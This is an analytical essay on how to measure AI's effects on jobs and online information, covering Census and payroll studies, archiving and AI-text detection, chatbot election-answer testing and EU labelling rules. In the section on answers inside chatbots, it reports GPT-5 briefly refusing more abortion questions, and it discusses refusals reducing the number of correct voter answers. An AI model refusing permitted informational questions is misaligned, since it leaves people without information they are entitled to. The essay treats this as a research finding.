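Between November 2025 and February 2026 the Census Bureau also asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the past six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 2.3 percent said AI had increased it, 2.0 percent said AI had reduced it, and 95.7 percent said nothing had changed. The answers were similar two years earlier, when 2.8 percent reported an increase and 2.6 percent a reduction. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al. 2026), a Census working paper, found that reductions were more common at firms that used AI in more parts of the business or invested more in it.

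These data are useful because the sample is large and the bureau has asked about employment twice. They are good evidence that not many firms had cut their workforce because of AI by early 2026. They can't show how many jobs were involved, since a firm reports only whether employment rose or fell. Managers also have to judge the cause, and may not count people they never hired. A company with 50 employees that would have hired two graduates if not for AI, but hired none, could reasonably answer that nothing had changed. The survey also can't count jobs lost at firms that closed because their rivals used AI better.

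Questions about tasks may give an earlier signal. AI had taken over some of employees' tasks at only about a tenth of the firms using it. Among those firms, the share that said it had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent in two years.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched evidence on AI and jobs comes from the records of ADP, a private company that runs the payroll for one in six American workers. The records include workers' ages and occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) use them to track employment since before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work a language model could help with or do, and compare workers of the same age across the groups.

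The latest revision, from August 2026, runs to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and risen about 10 percent in the other three. The gap is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19,$$

so young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The difference came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and the researchers found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

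The 19 percent gap may partly reflect young people taking jobs in one group instead of the other, so it doesn't show that AI destroyed 19 percent of these jobs. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers, and 5 people who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The groups now have 95 and 105 workers, a gap of almost 10 percent, although everyone has a job.

The payroll results are also compatible with what employers told the Census Bureau. If young people in exposed occupations are 2 percent of a firm's staff, a 19 percent fall in their number reduces its total employment by less than 0.4 percent, a change few managers would notice or report.

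The published figures for the gap can't all be compared because they use two measures. The researchers reported 13 percent for July 2025 and later 16 percent for October 2025, using a method that adjusts for each firm's overall hiring. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the August revision, gives 15 percent for July 2025 on the same measure as the new 19 percent. The gap therefore grew by 4 points in eleven months, rather than the 6 points found by subtracting the original 13 percent from 19.

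The main dispute is about when the decline began. In the unadjusted data, young workers in exposed occupations start to fall behind at about the time ChatGPT was released, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it. Interest rates were also rising, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the early decline. When they compare more and less exposed workers within the same firm in the same month, the difference becomes significant only in 2024.

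There is good evidence against some of the alternative explanations. The most exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The gap also remains when technology firms are excluded. But it shrinks after accounting for education, and some of the differences between occupations were visible before generative AI was in wide use. To take a made-up example, if exposed occupations had already been losing ground by 2 percent a year, that trend alone would have produced a gap of 7 percent by June 2026, leaving about 13 percent for everything that changed afterwards.

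Other datasets haven't settled the question. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where the three researchers work, cites a study by Tucker that found less hiring of young workers in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. After adjustment, some of that trend may have begun before the release. Johnston and Makridis, using data up to 2024, found that sectors more exposed to AI had gained jobs. It is fairly clear that young people in exposed occupations have done worse than their peers, but much less clear how much of this is due to AI.

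ADP's clients are also not a random sample of employers. The gap is larger in its data than in national surveys, particularly in education, health care and public administration. After improving how they process the records, the researchers found that the estimates that adjust for each firm's hiring depend more on the choice of method. ADP and the researchers should keep a fixed copy of the data behind each version, so that people in 2030 can tell a change in the labour market from a change in the processing.

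### Which records to keep

**Business surveys linked to payrolls.** At a Senate hearing in July 2026, the economist Liya Palagashvili recommended linking firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages. Managers would then only have to report whether their firms use AI, and researchers could work out the effect on jobs. The linked data need to cover several years before each firm adopted AI, because firms that use AI widely also tend to be doing better commercially and might have hired more people anyway.

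Palagashvili also wanted employers to include each worker's occupation in the wage records they already report. If a company replaces ten junior programmers with ten salespeople, its total employment stays the same, and only the occupation data show the change. Researchers would also need each worker's age and state. This is probably the most useful addition on the list, because it would give public researchers something like ADP's data for nearly every employer.

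Several witnesses at the hearing expected AI to change what people do at work more than it reduces the number of jobs. A translator who now mostly corrects machine translations has the same job title as before. Interviewers could ask a fixed sample of workers every few months how they divide their time and which tasks they do with AI.

Layoff records should include whether AI was one of the reasons and what other reasons the employer gave. But the gap for young workers comes mostly from reduced hiring, which layoff records don't capture. Later studies will also need monthly counts of new hires and job openings by occupation, with the level of experience required.

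**AI companies' usage data.** Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where people use it more to assist them. This finding depends on data about how people use AI, and AI companies have the fullest records of that. They could publish monthly totals by type of task, country and kind of customer, and report how often the model did the whole task. Totals would reveal little about any individual, especially if companies left out very small groups. If a company changed how it classifies conversations, it would need to use the old and new methods side by side for a while, as with a change of grader.

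If one company's customers move to a competitor, its usage figures will fall even if people use AI as much as before. Several companies would therefore have to report usage in the same categories.

### The AI Workforce PREPARE Act

A bipartisan bill in the US Senate would create some of these records. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025, and that the Democrat John Hickenlooper is its other main advocate. The bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys and set up an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department. The department would monitor how workers move between affected jobs and develop benchmarks for which tasks AI can automate. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but sharing data on their adoption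 of AI would remain voluntary. The bill had not become law when a Senate subcommittee discussed it on 29 July 2026, and both senators were still seeking support.

The voluntary data sharing is the weakest part, since companies that are quietly hiring fewer graduates have little reason to take part. The new survey questions could also make results harder to compare with earlier years if they replace old ones. One witness, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center, asked the senators to set standard definitions. The senators could also require that any new wording be tested on a random half of the sample.

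New duties would also need money and staff at a difficult time for BLS. President Trump fired McEntarfer as its commissioner after a disappointing jobs report for July 2025, as the Associated Press' *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report* (2025) recounts. Households' response rates have been falling for years, and budget cuts that reduced the number of interviews would add to the problem. In September 2025, a change in the national unemployment rate had to be at least 0.21 points to be statistically significant. With a quarter fewer interviews, it would have to be about 0.24, since

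$$\frac{0.21}{\sqrt{0.75}} \approx 0.24.$$

That is tolerable for the country as a whole. But the thresholds are about ten times higher for a group that makes up 1 percent of the sample, so its unemployment rate would have to change by 2.4 points instead of 2.1 to reach the threshold. Cuts would do the most harm to research on small groups, such as young workers in exposed occupations.

### Policies the data could test

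A rule on layoff disclosure might discourage employers from replacing people with AI, or it might just encourage them to give other reasons. To tell these apart, researchers could start asking a sample of employers now, in confidence, why they laid people off. Suppose 15 percent cite AI in confidence before the rule and 14 percent afterwards, but only 3 percent mention it in their public notices. In that case, the rule would have had little effect on AI layoffs, and most employers that made them would be concealing the reason. Researchers also need the size of each layoff from before the rule, to check whether employers respond by keeping layoffs just below the number that triggers disclosure.

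Researchers can study limits on deployment by comparing states, since these laws bind local employers rather than the makers of nationwide models. Suppose one state requires a person to handle certain kinds of customer complaint. The invented figures below show the employment of young workers, with the level before the law set at 100:

| | Exposed occupations, after | Other occupations, after |
|---|---|---|
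| State with the limit | 95 | 104 |
| Other states | 88 | 106 |

Comparing exposed occupations alone suggests that the limit saved 7 jobs in every 100. But other employment also grew more slowly in the state with the limit, which suggests that its economy was weaker. Taking this into account gives

$$(95 - 104) - (88 - 106) = -9 + 18 = 9.$$

This method, called triple differences, requires data on employment by occupation, age and state from before the law, so including occupation in wage records would be very valuable. Its estimate would still be misleading if companies moved the affected work to other states, because the state with the limit would lose jobs and the comparison states would gain them even if the national total stayed the same.

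Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax the industry to pay for training and a stronger safety net for displaced workers. A later study of the training would need people's earnings from well before they lost their jobs. Earnings just after a layoff are unusually low and, like Connecticut's road deaths after 1955, would probably move back towards normal without any help. If the programme had more applicants than places, officials could allocate the places by lottery and compare the earnings of applicants who got one with those of applicants who didn't.

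## Online information: keeping the text itself and not only the scores

BLS couldn't ask October's questions after the shutdown, and researchers similarly can't read the original version of a web page that its owner has rewritten unless someone saved a copy. Researchers who later study AI labelling rules, election rules and platforms' duties will need to know what was online before a rule began, how many people saw it, whether AI had made it and whether it carried a label. The cheapest record to keep is a score, such as the share of pages that a detector classes as AI-written, but researchers can't check or recalculate a score without the pages it was based on.

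### Archives and their gaps

Two nonprofit organisations hold the best-known public copies of the web. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine shows old versions of individual pages, and researchers studying the GDPR used it to recover old privacy policies. Common Crawl has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and publishes each scan. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.74 billion captured pages per scan since 2019.

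Both archives depend on websites letting their crawlers in. Many have stopped doing so, often because AI companies train their models on archived text. In August 2025, for example, Reddit said it would block the Wayback Machine from most of its pages.

Blocking can distort a trend as well as leave gaps. Suppose news sites make up 30 percent of an archive, and AI text appears on 10 percent of their pages and 30 percent of other sites' pages. AI's share of the whole archive is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24 percent. If all the news sites then block the archive, AI's share rises to 30 percent, even though nobody is writing differently. A later researcher could detect this from a dated list of the sites that blocked the archive. Most sites list the crawlers they admit in a small public file called robots.txt, and saving those files every week would cost little.

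Common Crawl keeps mainly text and code, not images, and misses most social media posts. Researchers used to get posts from the platforms, but much of that access has ended. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023. The following year, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which had let researchers search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see how many people reacted to them.

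Collecting old posts later doesn't work, because platforms delete the posts that a study of their duties would need to count. Suppose users post 1,000 scam adverts a month in both 2026 and 2030, and by 2030 the platform has removed 900 of each month's adverts from 2026. A researcher who collects both years' adverts in 2030, before the platform has removed any from the latest month, will conclude that scams have increased tenfold.

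### Researchers' access under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to some data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request data that is already public on the service. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data if they are studying "systemic risks" such as threats to elections or children.

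The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of services in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the Digital Services Act has no category for large AI services (Bruns 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). Companies have four months after designation to comply, so ChatGPT's duties begin in December. ChatGPT answers that researchers saved before then could serve as a baseline, with undesignated chatbots as a comparison group.

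In practice, access is still patchy. The Commission did not approve X's plan for giving researchers data until 16 July 2026, and the company has six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The Act also doesn't define "data", and Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026) criticises platforms for taking the word to mean anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. A later researcher who had only totals couldn't run a better AI detector on the original text.

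Researchers also can't use Article 40 to recover anything that a platform has already deleted. Those who have access should therefore request a random sample of posts from 2026 now, with the number of views each one received, even if they don't yet have a research question. Platforms' yearly risk assessments and audits are easier to get. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable public library of them. These documents can help show when a platform changed its safeguards, but they don't contain the posts.

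### How much of the web contains AI text

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. They randomly sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl scans going back to January 2019 and kept only those with at least 500 characters of text. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

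The share was 29.5 percent on .com sites but only about 6 percent on American government and university sites. It was also lower on the most widely linked sites (11.6 percent) than on the least linked (27.5 percent). AI writing may therefore make up a smaller share of what people read than of what is online. To find out, researchers need to know how many people visited each page.

Estimates for new material look different. Visokay and colleagues cite the firm Graphite's finding that AI's share of new English-language articles rose sharply and then stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Both findings could be right. Suppose AI writes 40 percent of new pages every year, and new pages replace a random fifth of the web each year. If AI text is on 10 percent of all pages at the start, it will be on 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 percent after one year and about 21 percent after two. If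 researchers looked at all pages, a law that took effect at the start would seem to have failed, even though AI's share of new pages hadn't risen. An archive should therefore record when each page first appeared.

The share of text written with AI also differs by type of publication. An audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers, which Visokay and colleagues also cite, found AI use in roughly 9 percent of the articles published in summer 2025, mostly in small local papers. For scientific papers, researchers can avoid detectors by comparing how often words that language models overuse, such as "delve", appear now and in earlier years. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues could do this with biomedical abstracts only because earlier ones still exist in full. They estimated that language models had helped to write at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts from 2024.

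### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Researchers can correct a detector's score in the same way as the score of an AI judge that grades chatbot replies. The detector's sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it leaves alone. In these terms, the correction is

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

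Suppose a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity flags 12 percent of pages. The true share is

$$\frac{0.12 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.85} \approx 0.082,$$

or 8.2 percent. Small errors in specificity matter a great deal when AI text is uncommon. If the specificity were really 93 percent, the true share would be only 6.0 percent.

Now suppose a labelling law takes effect, and publishers go on using AI just as much as before. Meanwhile, newer models write more like people, and the detector's sensitivity falls to 60 percent. It will flag

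$$0.60 \times 0.082 + 0.05 \times 0.918 \approx 0.095,$$

or 9.5 percent of pages. Someone who compares this with the earlier 12 percent will think that the law cut the use of AI text by a fifth.

If the archive holds the dated pages, researchers can avoid this mistake by running one newer detector on both sets and correcting both results. The archive should also hold images as original files, because platforms often compress uploads and strip hidden information.

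Visokay and colleagues could estimate their main detector's false alarm rate because Common Crawl had kept pages from before ChatGPT. They treated every flag on a page from before 2022 as a mistake. At the threshold they used, the detector should have flagged 1 percent of human texts, but it flagged 4.5 percent of the old English pages and 28.5 percent of the old bilingual ones. It seemed to be reacting partly to website templates. A stronger commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, so humans almost certainly wrote them.

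Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires texts known to be AI-written. For English, the main detector caught about 90 percent of fully AI-generated test texts, but only 72.5 percent after the researchers excluded a collection that resembled its training data. Using the higher figure would have understated AI's share by roughly 20 percent. For other languages, sensitivity was only 36.3 percent, and the test texts came from 2023 models. If 2026 models are harder to detect than the models in the test sets, the true share of AI text is probably above 24 percent.

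An archive needs reference texts as well as web pages. Every few months, someone should generate several thousand texts with the leading models of the time and commission some from people who write without AI. Later researchers could use these texts to measure how well any detector works on text from that period.

### Answers inside chatbots

Web crawlers can't copy the answers that chatbots give people in private. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that these answers have to be sampled continually because they change without notice, often disappear when the user closes the page, and increasingly depend on the data the service holds about that user. They can't be reconstructed later, even if a company keeps the model, because a chatbot that searches the web draws on the pages it finds that day. If a preserved model were asked a 2026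 question again in 2030, it would answer from 2030 pages.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots. About 42 percent of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, said they searched for information with them.

Metaxa and Engler's AI Watchman project asks models the same questions about hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 began to refuse more questions about abortion, and its refusal rate returned to normal a week later. A researcher who sampled on one random day a month would have had less than a one in four chance of noticing the change.

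A detailed public baseline already exists for the 2024 American election. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models 573 questions, each in 22 variations (12,606 versions in all), almost daily from July to November 2024. They separated questions whose answers should stay the same from those whose answers could change with the news. When answers to the stable questions shifted, the likely cause was a change to the model or the software around it. Some shifts were abrupt, and not all of them matched an announced update.

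Researchers also need to vary the user. The New York Times article *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* (Hsu) describes research on this at MIT, where the team thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. One approach is to keep a set of test accounts with fixed locations and histories and ask the same questions from each. The questions should resemble what people actually ask, as Penn Mediated, a research project on AI and civic debate, recommends.

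### The chatbot test before the 2026 midterms

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had analysed more than 150,000 answers by late October.

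In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9 percent of answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's contained a wrong or outdated fact.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the developer interface and the website and found them similar. That is a reasonable reply, but the comparison was internal, and publishing the paired answers would let others check it. Each answer should also be stored with the name of the interface that produced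 it. Otherwise, a later test that used only the website could show an improvement caused only by the change of interface.

People don't use the seven services equally, so the 13.9 percent doesn't estimate how often voters get wrong answers. An equal mix of answers from Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT would be wrong about 23 percent of the time. If ChatGPT gave 90 percent of the answers and the other two 5 percent each, the figure would be about 12 percent. Companies could help by publishing how many election questions they receive. Anthropic has published a similar but narrower figure, reporting that people asked who or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of American Claude conversations in one week of September.

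Failure rates also depend on how each study defines failure. In a separate test, the research group ISD found a failure rate of 29 percent for general questions in English, about twice Gardner's figure (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). But that rate includes answers that were only incomplete or unclear. Outdated and inaccurate answers made up 12 percent, which is close to Gardner's 13.9. Anyone who has the full answers from both tests can grade them by the same definition.

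An election rule could also reduce errors by making chatbots refuse more questions. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a chatbot answers 72 correctly, gets 14 wrong and refuses 14. After the rule, it answers 43 correctly, gets 7 wrong and refuses 50. The number of errors halves, but voters get far fewer correct answers. Refusals already vary by language. Gardner reports that 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

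The archive should also keep the pages that chatbots cite. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every American county. Many of the mistakes came from websites that had wrong information and also seemed to be partly AI-written. Without copies of those pages, a later researcher couldn't tell whether a drop in mistakes came from better chatbots or more accurate websites.

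### The EU's labelling duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish a deepfake, or AI text on a matter of public interest, must disclose it. According to Net Influencer, the article exempts AI that only assists with editing and text that an editor has approved, and sets a lighter duty for satire and art.

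| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Disclosing chatbots, deepfakes and AI text on public-interest topics | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking output, for systems placed on the market on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking output, for older systems | 2 December 2026 |

An amendment that took effect in July set the later date for older systems (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the delay doesn't cover the other transparency duties.

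All of these dates have now passed, so nobody can start a new baseline from before the duties. Researchers can only use what people saved at the time, including Common Crawl's scans up to July 2026 and original files generated with older systems before 2 December. They should collect these files now, before the owners delete them. They can also still record a baseline for enforcement. According to the business federation FEDIL, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies may respond more to the first fine than they did to the start date.

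The staggered dates allow a comparison between older systems, which had until December to comply, and newer systems, which had the duty throughout. Suppose older systems marked 40 percent of their images in November and 90 percent in January, while newer systems went from 85 to 88 percent. The estimated effect of the December deadline is (90 − 40) − (88 − 85) = 47 percentage points. If some companies had prepared early, as seems likely, this estimate would understate the law's full effect.

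Researchers could also send the same prompts on the same day from accounts inside and outside the EU. But if a company marks its output everywhere because of the EU's law, this comparison will show no effect. Comparing American states fails for the same reason when a model is sold nationwide.

To study visible disclosures, researchers could use AI text on topics outside the law as the comparison group. If disclosure becomes more common on AI-written political news but not on AI-written hotel descriptions, the law is a plausible reason. Publishers might instead avoid disclosure by having an editor quickly approve the text, so researchers should record whether each page names a responsible editor. FEDIL notes that older content needs no retroactive label, which is another reason to record publication dates.

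A mark helps a viewer only if it survives copying and the viewer notices it. If companies mark 90 percent of AI images, 40 percent of those marks survive an upload, and half of viewers notice the resulting label, viewers will notice a label in only 18 percent of views. A later study would need to measure each step separately to find out where the law was failing.

An archive needs the whole page, not just the article, because a label may sit in a footer or in hidden code. Visokay and colleagues used software that extracts a page's main text and discards menus and other standard elements. This is sensible for detecting AI writing, but it could also remove the label. Some machine-readable marks can be detected only with the provider's own tool, so an archive also needs a working copy of each tool.

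### Copyright and privacy

Publishers reasonably object that an AI company can download an open archive and train on their articles without paying, and that readers may then ask a chatbot instead of visiting their sites. If the only choice is between an open archive and no archive, more publishers will block the archive's crawlers.

A closed research archive would avoid much of this conflict. Researchers could run a detector on the archive's computers and take away only the results, and the archive could bar AI training. It also wouldn't need to copy the whole web. Visokay and colleagues used about 72,000 pages from each scan, which would take roughly 7 gigabytes at 100 kilobytes a page. EU copyright law already lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, but elsewhere they may need publishers' permission.

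Privacy is a harder problem, because people delete posts for good reasons and a permanent copy keeps what they wanted removed. Removing names often doesn't protect them, since anyone who remembers a sentence can search for it. But if an archive honours every deletion, it will gradually lose a biased selection of posts, probably including many that were false or cruel.

Archives could treat institutions and private people differently. News sites, companies, governments and political advertisers have little claim to have their public statements deleted, so an archive could keep those indefinitely. It could also keep a small, sealed random sample of ordinary users' posts, grade each post soon after collection, and delete the text when its author asks. It would keep the grades, the month and the reason for removal, but nothing that identifies the author. Researchers couldn't run a new detector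 on the deleted posts, but they would know how many were missing and how the old detector had classified them.
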